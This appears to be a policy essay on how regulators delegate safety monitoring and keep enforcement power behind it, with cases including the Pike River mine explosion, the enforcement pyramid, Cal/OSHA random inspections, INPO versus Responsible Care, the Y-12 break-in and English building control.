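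British law has let recognised unions appoint safety representatives, with the right to inspect the workplace, since the late 1970s. Using a 1990 survey of British workplaces, Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) found that factories where unions chose all the workers on a joint safety committee had about 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than those where management handled safety alone. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2007) also concluded that committees with some union-chosen members did better than those with none. These results are encouraging but far from conclusive. The comparisons have the same selection and reporting problems as the American ones, and most studies outside mining that Morantz reviewed found no statistically significant reduction in accidents from unions.

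### The Pike River disaster

New Zealand's coal miners once had check inspectors, known as workmen's inspectors. They couldn't stop work, but if they reported that a mine was dangerous, its manager had to send a copy of the report to the government's mines inspector. After a serious accident, they could accompany the government inspector and write their own report. They lost this role under the Health and Safety in Employment Act 1992, which gave employers a general duty to take all practicable steps to keep workers safe.

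The government abolished the dedicated mines inspectorate at the end of the 1990s and moved its inspectors to the Department of Labour. RNZ's *Mine changes led to Pike tragedy, inquiry told* (2011) reports testimony from Robin Hughes, a former chief inspector of coal mines, that the government had ignored the inspectors' strong objections. By 2010 the department had only two mining inspectors, who also had to cover quarries and other kinds of mine. The Pike River Royal Commission's *Commission's Report* found that the two inspectors could not carry out their legal duties.

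Pike River Coal had one mine and urgently needed income. It had predicted it would produce more than a million tonnes a year by 2008, but by November 2010 it had shipped only 42,000 tonnes in total. In September 2010 it began hydro mining, which cuts coal with a jet of water and can release large amounts of methane. Methane explodes easily when it makes up 5 to 15 percent of the air. The company offered workers a $13,000 bonus for reaching a production target by late September, and the bonus shrank with each week they were late.

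The workers reported many problems, and the Pike River Royal Commission later analysed 1,083 of their incident reports. In the last 48 days before the explosion, there were 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels. But nobody at the company analysed the reports systematically. The engineering and production departments sometimes had up to 70 unfinished investigations, some more than a year old. In October the mine manager wrote off the backlog to make a fresh start.

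The joint safety committee couldn't find out when the mine would have a second exit, which was its most important question. The main way out was a tunnel 2.3 kilometres long. In March 2010 the committee's chair asked about progress on the second exit. The company planned to build an underground refuge with fresh air in the meantime, but completed only a makeshift version. In September the committee asked for a firm date for the exit. It had no reply by October, and in November it was still waiting for a manager to report back. Only five of its ten representatives attended the November meeting, and at some meetings managers outnumbered workers.

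The right to refuse dangerous work was of little use to workers because the company didn't tell them how dangerous the mine had become. Even its safety manager, Neville Rockhouse, did not know that underground supervisors had recorded methane levels of 5 percent in October. The law required the company to report these readings to the Department of Labour, but it did not, and the department assumed that the mine was complying.

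To keep mining machines running, workers sometimes made the danger worse by bypassing the sensors that cut the machines' power when methane reached a set level. One admitted briefly taping a plastic bag over a methane monitor on the morning of 19 November. The mine exploded at 3:45 that afternoon, killing 29 men, including one of Rockhouse's sons. Another son was one of the two survivors.

The Pike River Royal Commission thought that check inspectors might have made a difference. This seems right, because the mine's records already contained warnings and someone independent of the company needed to read them. The old workmen's inspectors could have reported these warnings to the government, but the department had too few inspectors to respond properly, so a power to stop mining would probably have helped more.

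### Reform in New Zealand and the Queensland model

The commission recommended that trained representatives in underground coal mines should be able to inspect the mine and stop work when there was an immediate danger of serious harm. Workers would automatically receive the results of safety monitoring and investigations. Unions could appoint check inspectors with the same powers. These inspectors would need at least the qualification of a mine deputy, who supervises work underground.

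The Department of Labour had also called for greater worker involvement, but the miners' union objected that the department's proposals fell well short of the Australian system, according to RNZ's *department's safety standards criticised at inquiry*. The union welcomed the government's reform bill in 2013 but still had "significant concerns about the weakening of worker participation" (EPMU's *Miners’ union welcomes Pike River legislation* (2013)). Parliament passed the reforms later that year, and a new regulator, WorkSafe New Zealand, took over safety inspections in December. New Zealand's mining law now provides for site representatives and for industry representatives whom a union or group of workers can appoint. Both can require a mine to suspend work when there is a serious risk.

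The Pike River Royal Commission's main model was Queensland's system. Workers at each mine elect site representatives, the union appoints industry representatives, and both can stop dangerous work. The commission found that Queensland miners were more willing to report problems to the industry representatives than to government inspectors. The mines inspectorates in Queensland and neighbouring New South Wales supported the arrangement and did not think the representatives abused their powers. The inspectorates' view is useful evidence because they had to deal with any abuse, but it doesn't show how many accidents the representatives prevented.

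Queensland's mining companies have been less enthusiastic. In International Coal News, a union leader accused their industry body of wanting to add a layer of bureaucracy before representatives could close a dangerous mine. The system also has limits. It did not prevent an explosion at Queensland's Grosvenor mine in May 2020 that severely burned five workers.

### Objections to giving workers more power

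The committee at Pike River is evidence for the objection that worker participation can be an empty formality. The remedy is to set a deadline for the employer's answer and send any refusal to the regulator. The commission proposed a similar rule for mine managers. An employer who rejected a manager's safety proposal would have to explain why in writing, with a copy to the regulator. Braithwaite's compliance director similarly had to report any overruling.

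Employers worry more about workers with real power. New Zealand's coal association and Solid Energy, the country's largest coal company, warned that check inspectors could use safety complaints to put pressure on employers in unrelated disputes. The commission received no evidence that this had happened in Queensland. The risk is still plausible, because stopping a mine immediately costs its owner money. At two Australian companies, below-average safety was more common at mines with both strong unions and hostile labour relations, though poor safety may have caused some of the hostility.

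The commission's answer was to let check inspectors stop work only when they reasonably believed there was an immediate danger. They would refer other concerns to a government inspector, and the regulator could remove anyone who misused the power. A regulator could also check whether stoppages became more frequent during pay negotiations.

The hardest objection to answer is that workers may gain from taking risks. The bonus at Pike River rewarded speed, but the sensors' constant interruptions also gave workers a reason to bypass them. Regulators should discourage bonuses that depend on production alone.

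Employees who own shares have a similar conflict. Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year and is due to receive $2 million in shares over the next four years. If the company fires the engineer for reporting a danger, a year's back pay covers only a small part of the loss, so the legal remedy has to include the shares. Even if the engineer keeps the job, a 10 percent fall in the share price after the report would cost the engineer $200,000. Some AI company employees have publicly warned of dangers despite such incentives, but a regulator can't count on everyone to do so.

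### When worker voice protects outsiders

The coal studies count injuries to miners, so they can't show whether worker voice protects the public. It is most likely to protect outsiders when they face the same hazard as workers, such as a hospital infection that can spread to both nurses and patients. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2022) cites a study of California hospitals between 1996 and 2005, in which patients received substantially better care at hospitals where a union had won an election. Those hospitals may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with staff using their influence to improve conditions for patients.

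Workers have less reason to object when a product endangers its users rather than the people making it. Factory workers at PIP, which made breast implants, did not have to use the implants themselves, and they could have lost their jobs for exposing the company's fraud. A right to refuse dangerous work usually doesn't help in such cases, because it covers danger to the worker. The same is true at an AI company, where a harmful model may be no more dangerous to the staff than to anyone else.

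| Who is in danger | Example | Most useful powers |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly workers | A roof fall in a mine | Inspection by representatives, refusal of dangerous work, and stop-work orders |
| Workers and outsiders | An infection in a hospital | The same powers, extended to dangers to the public |
| Mainly outsiders | A faulty medical implant | Whistleblower protection and a direct route to the regulator |

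Lawmakers have sometimes been slow to protect workers who report public dangers. Congress gave many American food workers whistleblower protection only in 2011, two years after the outbreak caused by Peanut Corporation's products.

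## Keeping enough inspection and punishment behind the delegation

A worker or safety manager who reports a danger still depends on somebody who can make the firm fix it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes coal-mine safety directors and directors of nursing who took a government inspector aside and explained that head office had refused to pay for a repair. They showed the inspector the problem and the files recording it, expecting the company to pay once an official insisted. One administrator said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor."

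A regulator that delegates monitoring can do fewer routine inspections, but it still needs enforcement capacity, meaning enough staff, expertise, access and penalties of its own to make the threat of inspection or punishment believable. If managers think the regulator will never visit or punish them, they can safely ignore a compliance director who threatens to report them.

### The enforcement pyramid

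Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid, which they thought might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, has six levels, and the regulator moves up only when a milder one fails:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
5. A temporary shutdown or suspension of the firm's licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The pyramid is wide at the bottom because the regulator should settle most cases by persuasion. When a firm starts complying, the regulator moves back down. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite compares this approach with John Scholz's game-theory model, in which the regulator and the firm each cooperate until the other cheats, then retaliate, and forgive once the cheating stops.

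Persuasion comes first partly because it is cheaper than prosecution, and inspectors who prosecute every violation spend their time in court. Threats can also make an honest firm less cooperative. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who claims too large a deduction by mistake. If the auditor treats the taxpayer as a cheat, the taxpayer tries to win the dispute instead of trying to understand the law. Employees also tell a friendly inspector more than a hostile one, which may be the most important advantage for a regulator that relies on other people's monitoring.

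Escalation is necessary because firms can gain by stalling. If the regulator always negotiates, a firm that holds out at least postpones the cost of complying and may win a concession. Higher penalties and more frequent inspections can cancel that gain.

This works only if the regulator can use the upper levels. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of an agency whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. The agency can justify such a drastic step only for an extraordinary offence, and the station's managers know this. Most violations may therefore go unpunished, even though the law looks severe.

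A regulator therefore needs several sanctions between a warning and a shutdown. Suppose there are five offences, from A (the mildest) to E (the worst), and the law provides only two penalties, one suited to C and the other to D. The public would consider either penalty too harsh for A and B, so those offences go unpunished. Both penalties are too light for E, so a bold firm may profit from committing it.

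The problem is especially serious when the public can't easily do without the firm, as with a power company or a major aircraft manufacturer. The FAA's limit on 737 MAX production after the door-plug accident was a useful intermediate sanction because it put pressure on Boeing without closing its factories.

Severe sanctions also take money and staff time from the regulator, as Braithwaite (2005) acknowledges in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*. A regulator can save money by making the firm help with its own punishment. The Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the company's misconduct and on which senior managers it should dismiss or demote.

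### Evidence that escalation works

Ayres and Braithwaite's own evidence is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers but rarely or never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over banks, for example, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and suspected that their powers made firms cooperate. But the study could not measure how well firms complied, and an agency that never uses its powers may instead have been captured.

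Some regulators rely on bluffing. British water-pollution inspectors could expect courts to impose only trivial fines, so they stressed the humiliation of appearing in court and gave firms the impression that prosecution was inevitable. Such a bluff can work for years, but one firm willing to go to court can expose it.

Better evidence comes from the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes repeat and serious offenders as "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines. A Texas oil refinery entered this category in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak containing benzene. The next year, it received double the usual fine for a minor release like its earlier ones. The refinery left the category in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control, which included better emissions monitors.

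Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used data on American industrial plants to model how the plants respond to this system. They estimated that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher if total fines stayed the same, and that keeping damage at its existing level would take 519 percent more in fines. These figures come from simulations, so they depend on the model's assumptions about how plants weigh fines against the cost of new equipment. In a 2019 draft of the study, making fines rise even more steeply for high priority violators had only a small effect. Treating repeat offenders more severely therefore seems important, but the extra severity need not be extreme.

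### Political pressure on enforcement

The pyramid depends on the regulator being free to escalate to harsher penalties. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's book, argues that they don't take the many subtle influences of interest groups seriously enough, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. An industry can avoid harsher penalties without winning in court if it persuades politicians to cut the agency's budget or the agency's leaders to stop at warning letters.

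American enforcement changed sharply in the 1980s while the available sanctions stayed largely the same. According to figures collected by Ayres and Braithwaite, EPA enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen by 1982 to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they rose by 1984 to 30 percent above the 1977 level. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed no penalties above $100,000 in President Reagan's first term and 57 in his second.

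Ayres and Braithwaite propose to counter capture by giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation, so that a regulator and an industry can't quietly reach a lenient deal. For example, unions could monitor a firm that resists compliance. This would make some deals harder to hide, but the groups have their own interests, and an industry may try to win them over too.

*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (Mascini, 2013) suggests that practitioners like the pyramid partly because it endorses the professional autonomy they want. The same autonomy makes it easy for regulators to stay at the bottom of the pyramid without explaining why. A legislature can limit this by requiring the agency to publish its criteria for escalation and to give written reasons when it doesn't follow them. The law can also make punishment automatic for the most serious violations.

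The objection is a good reason to watch who decides when to escalate, but not to give the regulator fewer sanctions, because an industry can resist a weak regulator even more easily.

### What random inspections achieve

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators often visit workplaces that have just had an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison may overstate the inspection's effect.

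California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by randomly choosing some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. The researchers paired each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in size when there was more than one option.

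In testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) described a study that counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of firms' safety logs. Inspectors often order firms to keep fuller logs, he explained, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

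In the table of results, the ranges for injuries and their cost are converted from the published figures, which appear to be on a logarithmic scale.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a random inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 9.4% fewer | 2% to 16% fewer |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8% to 40% lower |
| Employment | 2.7% higher | 0.5% lower to 5.8% higher |
| Payroll | 0.5% higher | 2% lower to 3% higher |
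| Sales | 0.2% higher | 8.4% lower to 8.8% higher |

The fall in injuries lasted at least five years. Inspections did not appear to put firms out of business, since 4.4 percent of the inspected firms failed to survive until 2006, against 5.6 percent of the others. Levine estimated very roughly that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years.

A later study of federal inspections, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), found a similar effect. In that study, each randomly assigned OSHA inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9 percent.

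Together, these studies are strong evidence that a government inspection makes a dangerous workplace safer. They probably understate the benefit, because the fear of an inspection may also make uninspected firms more careful. But they don't show that every extra inspection is worthwhile. The extra government inspections in Gujarat may have added little because the plants already had two visits a year and seldom faced tough penalties for moderate violations.

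By contrast, OSHA can visit less than 1 percent of the roughly 8 million American workplaces it covers, even with help from state agencies, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). If that is the yearly rate and OSHA chose workplaces at random, the average workplace would wait more than a century between visits.

Choosing the right workplaces to inspect can therefore help a great deal. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to send inspectors where they would prevent the most. But targeting depends on good data. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) warns that an agency that relies on injury rates alone will visit many firms that comply fully and miss dangerous firms that keep inaccurate records. The article suggests that financial trouble and violations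 of other agencies' rules would probably be better warning signs.

Under co-regulation, much of the regulator's information about firms comes from the firms themselves. The regulator should therefore choose some inspections at random, even when it has a good system for targeting the rest. A firm can't avoid a random inspection by reporting few problems, and random inspections show the regulator what its targeting has missed.

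### When firms follow through on a promise to police themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy offers smaller penalties to companies that agree to monitor their own compliance systematically and disclose violations they find. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. They treated taking part in such a programme as a commitment to self-regulate and examined whether compliance improved.

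Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to do so.

Inspections and threats thus had different effects. A plant that expects inspectors has a reason to make its monitoring work, while one that signs up under threat may only want to end the threat. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice to keep punishment in the background. However, threats were not assigned at random, so plants that volunteered without one may have been more committed from the start.

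The poor compliers may have lacked the money or skill to monitor themselves properly, or they may have made the commitment just to look respectable. The statistics alone can't show which is true. A plant without the skill needs help, and an insincere one needs to face punishment, but the regulator shouldn't reduce inspections at either because the plant has promised to monitor itself.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a related study of the Audit Policy, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether companies that report their own violations deserve more trust. On average, facilities that reported their own violations and committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. But among these facilities, only those with clean records improved. Regulators gave them what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday" and did not significantly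 reduce their scrutiny of the others. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that the reduced scrutiny of disclosers seemed justified.

According to Toffel and Short, a promise distinguishes good firms from bad ones only if bad firms find it too burdensome to fake. Disclosure is valuable because admitting a violation to a regulator is burdensome. By contrast, a company could join the EPA's WasteWise recycling programme with a short online form and choose its own goals. A review they cite found that participants in voluntary environmental programmes did no better than non-participants.

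Levine's testimony gives another reason to distrust the reported results of such programmes. OSHA said that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt firms from routine inspections, had injury rates far below their industries' averages. But firms needed a below-average rate to join and to stay in, so members' rates would have been low even if the programmes had no effect on safety.

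Fewer inspections are a natural reward for honest disclosure, but close surveillance was one of the conditions under which firms followed through. A regulator can inspect a firm with a clean record less often without exempting it entirely. It should end this privilege if a random inspection finds violations that the firm's own monitors should have caught.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

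Industries can also create their own monitoring bodies. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people.

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognise poor practice and have no reason to protect the plant's managers. INPO rates the plant and discusses the ratings with the industry's chief executives, which puts pressure on the worst performers. It keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly.

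A strong regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), backs up INPO. It licenses every reactor, keeps its own inspectors at each plant and can order a shutdown. The operators' mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. Federal law requires operators to share the cost of compensating the public for a major accident at any reactor, so each has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

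INPO's influence has limits. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the two top executives left in 1988. In this case at least, peer pressure worked much better after the regulator had used one of its strongest sanctions.

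Responsible Care began in the United States with no comparable backing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, dates it to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Nash compared the environmental codes of several American trade associations and found that they emerged in industries the public distrusted or considered inherently unsafe. Companies in Responsible Care promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but at first no outsider checked whether they did.

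This made it easy for a chemical company to join and free-ride, benefiting from the industry's better reputation without paying for cleaner plants. If it had an accident, the whole industry would share the blame.

King and Lenox studied the programme's performance in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox's research covered 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for plant size and products. Members reduced pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Joining may not have slowed them down, because members may have differed from other companies in ways the adjustment missed. But the result does not support the idea that the programme made them cleaner.

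The programme did help the industry financially. Before it began, an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others with related operations. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports that these losses were much smaller afterwards. Yet King's research found that the programme neither attracted more responsible firms nor improved its members' performance. Investors may have taken membership as a sign of safety, even though nobody had checked whether members were doing what they had promised.

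| Feature | INPO | Responsible Care in its early years |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked members | Teams from INPO and other operators | Members themselves |
| Who took part | Every American nuclear operator | Part of the chemical industry |
| What stood behind it | A licensing regulator, an insurer and shared accident costs | General environmental law and pressure from the public |
| Measured effect | No clean estimate | Slower improvement than the industry as a whole |

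INPO's effect is harder to isolate because every operator joined, which left no American plants outside the scheme for comparison. Emergency shutdowns became much less common during INPO's first decades, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators improved their training and equipment. Later, competition in electricity markets gave companies another reason to avoid shutdowns. INPO's confidentiality also makes it hard for outside researchers to test whether a bad rating leads to improvement.

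The comparison supports outside checks and sanctions, but two cases can't settle the question. Nuclear operators could share information and put pressure on each other more easily than chemical companies because there were far fewer of them, they all made the same product, and most did not compete for customers when INPO began. The chemical industry's association also later required outside certification, so the early results don't show how its revised programme performs. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, reaches a similar conclusion from a wider range of schemes. It finds that effective schemes use pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third-party checks.

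### Measuring enforcement capacity

An evaluator can easily look up a regulator's legal powers, but also has to find out whether the regulator can use them. Five measures give a reasonable indication of this.

| Measure | What to compare | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors per site | Qualified inspectors, and the days they spend on site, against the number and size of sites | Official headcounts may include administrators or staff with other duties |
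| Share of reports back-checked | Repeat inspections against all reports from firms and auditors | Easy cases may make up most of the sample |
| Pay against industry | The regulator's pay for a specialist against what regulated firms offer | Average pay can hide a shortage in one critical skill |
| Time from finding to sanction | The date of discovery against the date the firm paid or stopped | Averages may leave out cases that are still open |
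| Largest penalty against the gain | The most the regulator can realistically impose against what the firm saves | The legal maximum may be much more than courts ever impose |

The number of inspectors per site is the simplest measure, but it is a poor guide to their expertise, and a lack of expertise was part of the problem at the FAA's Boeing office. A regulator overseeing six AI developers could have several inspectors for each and still be unable to follow the technical work. An evaluator should ask how many inspectors could challenge a firm's safety analysis without the firm's help.

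Regulators lack such people largely because of pay. In 2002 Congress allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to pay more than the ordinary federal scale, partly because its lawyers and accountants could earn far more elsewhere. Where a regulator can't match industry pay, the evaluator should look at how long posts stay vacant and how many inspectors leave to work for firms they used to inspect. Some movement between regulator and industry is useful, since people from industry know where to look for problems, but an inspector who hopes for a job at a firm may go easy on it.

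When judging whether enough reports are back-checked, the evaluator should consider the penalty for a false report, since smaller penalties call for more back-checks. The evaluator should also consider who chooses the reports to back-check, because a firm that can predict which ones will be chosen needs to be honest only in those.

Suppose a firm saves $10 million by skipping a safety test, and the regulator has a 25 percent chance of finding out. The fine has to exceed $10 million ÷ 0.25, or $40 million, before the firm loses money on average by skipping the test. If the firm pays the fine five years later and could earn 10 percent a year on its money until then, the minimum rises to about $64 million. If the largest possible fine is $1 million, the firm gains at least $9.75 million on average by skipping the test.

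The EPA's method of setting fines deals with part of this problem. According to the 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues, a fine under the Clean Air Act has one component for the seriousness of the violation and another for the economic benefit the plant gained from it. Recovering the benefit helps, but in the example it would cost the firm only $2.5 million on average because the regulator catches one violation in four, so the component for seriousness has to supply the rest.

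The evaluator should also ask when the regulator last used its two strongest sanctions. If it never has, firms may be complying well, or the regulator may lack the nerve to use them. The regulator's files may help the evaluator tell which, particularly if they record cases where inspectors recommended a severe sanction and senior officials refused.

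## Recognising a failing arrangement and taking tasks back

A regulator may also leave its strongest sanctions unused because it doesn't know anything is wrong. Delegated monitoring can fail for years while the reports show no problems, since the people who write them may be the ones who have stopped checking. The regulator therefore needs some signs of failure that don't depend on the reports being true.

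### Warning signs

| Sign | Why it suggests a problem | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just inside the legal limit | Real measurements usually spread out, so someone may be adjusting them, as auditors did in Gujarat | The firm runs its process close to the limit on purpose |
| Years pass without an adverse finding | Even a well-run site has some faults, and a competent checker should find a few | The site is very good, or few inspections took place |
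| Back-checks differ widely from the original reports | Two people who measure the same thing should get similar results | Conditions changed between the visits |
| A firm replaces its auditor after a bad report | The next auditor learns what an honest report costs | The contract had ended, or the auditor was poor |
| Internal safety staff leave | They often learn of a problem first, and may have lost an argument about it | Another employer offered more money |
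| Repairs wait while performance ratings stay high | Whoever sets the ratings is probably not counting the broken equipment | The firm has a good temporary substitute |

The significance of a clean record depends on the number of inspections. If a competent inspector would find a violation on 5 percent of visits, the chance of finding none in ten visits is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so a clean record that short means very little. The chance of finding none in 60 visits is only about 5 percent, and a regulator should ask why no violations were found.

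Gaps between reports and back-checks are usually the best evidence that an arrangement is failing, because the firm doesn't control the back-checks. The direction of the gap matters as much as its size. Honest mistakes should make a plant look worse about as often as better, so a checker whose errors nearly always favour the firm is probably not just careless.

Departures are weaker evidence, but the regulator can easily follow them up by interviewing the person who left. Deferred repairs are even easier to spot. The regulator often already has both the repair list and the ratings and only has to compare them, though nobody did so at one American nuclear weapons plant.

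### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Contractors run it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. In 2012 the site planned to spend about $150 million on security, and it had a reputation as one of the most secure in the country.

Early on 28 July 2012, three antiwar activists cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the plant's highly enriched uranium. One of them was an 82-year-old nun (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*). They defaced the building with spray paint and blood, according to Security Magazine, and beat on its wall with a hammer.

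The alarms worked, but the guards responded badly. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how one guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders, who were in the picture. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers. The first guard on the scene did not notice the activists until they walked up to the patrol vehicle and surrendered.

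A fixed camera covering the area where the activists got in had also been out of service for about six months. A second security feature, which would probably have revealed them as soon as they entered the fenced zone, wasn't working either. Nobody knew how long it had been broken, because the staff who tested it checked only that it was sending a signal.

The Department of Energy required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, but Y-12 did not class its cameras as critical, so their repair could wait. At least one other NNSA weapons site, the Pantex plant in Texas, did class its cameras as critical. Y-12's maintenance workers were also installing an $85 million security upgrade without extra staff, and the repair backlog grew. Within a day of the break-in, Y-12 reclassified the cameras as critical.

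Federal officials had known about the backlog, since they received the same daily list of degraded equipment as the contractor's managers. But NNSA had adopted a system under which contractors assessed their own performance, and officials at the site told the inspector general that they could no longer intervene. They believed they could not make the contractor repair a fault if it had identified the problem and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm went off near a dead camera. One official said they had been instructed not to evaluate "how" contractors did their work, and to focus on whether they accomplished the mission. Another said that a contractor could decide never to repair a device because of the cost, which made the substitute permanent.

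The site's ratings stayed high throughout. Since at least 2010, its quarterly reports to the head of nuclear security had described the security systems and guards favourably. Those reports were based on the contractors' self-assessments, and NNSA then used them to give the contractors high marks. Neither the contractors nor the federal officials worked out how all the broken equipment on the daily lists affected the security of a whole building or area.

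A federal team had tested the site's alarm system in May 2012 and found that it would very probably detect an intruder. The alarms did detect the activists, but the team had not tested whether guards would respond to them.

Problems with the guards' test and training records predated the break-in. In 2004 the inspector general found that two guards had seen computer simulations of a performance test before taking it. The office had also received information about similar conduct going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 it found that guards had signed attendance sheets for training they never received. A few weeks after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's guard test in a contractor's patrol vehicle, according to a follow-up report by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General.

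Self-assessment explains only part of what went wrong. One contractor managed the cameras and fences and another managed the guards, and their priorities conflicted. The guard contractor had ended nightly patrols inside the site after NNSA told it to plan for a smaller budget. Federal officials also had a reason to blame the policy for their own inaction, but the main finding does not rest on their word, because the daily lists and the favourable reports are written records. The officials had enough information to demand that the contractor fix the camera, but thought they had no authority to do so.

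NNSA kept using contractors to guard the plant rather than its own employees. It put the guards under the contractor responsible for the equipment and told that contractor to explain why it should keep its contract. Officials also considered requiring federal approval for substitute measures, as Pantex already did. The inspector general recommended periodic in-depth reviews of the contractors' work and checks on the accuracy of the information they supplied. These remedies are sensible because the government most needed to take back the power to check the contractors and order repairs.

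### Private building inspectors in England

In England, the failure was slower and involved hundreds of organisations. Building control means checking that construction meets the building regulations. Councils did this until the Building Act 1984 allowed private inspectors to compete with them. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up to review the system, says the only competitor at first was a private body, the National House Building Council, and that others joined after 1997. About 80 private firms and 250 councils now do the work, and for most buildings the developer chooses between them.

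Competition gave inspectors a reason to keep their fees low and be undemanding. In 2012–13 the government also removed several requirements for builders to notify the council at key stages of construction, which made the number of visits more negotiable. The panel heard of houses and extensions that inspectors visited only at completion, when they could no longer see some structural defects.

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The public inquiry found that private inspectors' commercial interest in winning and keeping clients conflicted with their role as "guardians of the public interest". It found that councils had a similar conflict because they competed for the same work.

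The inspectors responsible for Grenfell Tower's refurbishment, however, were public employees of the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, the council that owned the building. The fire therefore gives little reason to think that public inspection is enough to prevent a disaster. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) states that the issues before the English panel do not relate to Scotland, which has no mix of public and private inspectors. That is true of competition for clients, but any council that inspects its own buildings has a conflict of interest.

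Councils were also supposed to step in when private inspection failed. A private inspector cannot order a builder to stop or correct the work, and has to hand the case to the council for formal action. The Building Control Independent Panel heard that some firms delayed handing cases over to avoid upsetting clients. Councils also inherit unfinished projects when a private firm closes, as the Assent Group did. Many councils had too few staff for the extra work because they had lost people to private firms that paid more. England is already about 2,000 inspectors short, and the panel expects another 1,500 to retire by 2035.

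The panel concluded that nobody designing a system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator. It recommended fewer, larger public bodies that would eventually assign an inspector to each project, though private firms could still do much of the inspection. SOCOTEC Building Control's *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026) reports that the government's initial response promised further analysis, so most builders can still choose their regulator.

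### What it cost to take high-rise approvals back

For high-rise homes, Parliament had already ended that choice. The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator, which took over building control for these buildings in October 2023. A developer now needs the regulator's approval before starting work (gateway 2) and again on completion (gateway 3). By law, the regulator has 12 weeks to decide a gateway 2 application for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one.

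The regulator did not have the staff to do this, so it borrowed inspectors and engineers from councils, private firms and other bodies, and formed a new team for each application. Andy Roe, who became its chair in 2025, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025) that the regulator allowed six of its 12 weeks just to assemble a team, and that the members had other jobs with other priorities. Only about 450 inspectors in the country had the top qualification and were free to do the work. By October 2025 the median decision took 43 weeks, or 48 in London, and 91 old applications covering 33,000 homes were waiting.

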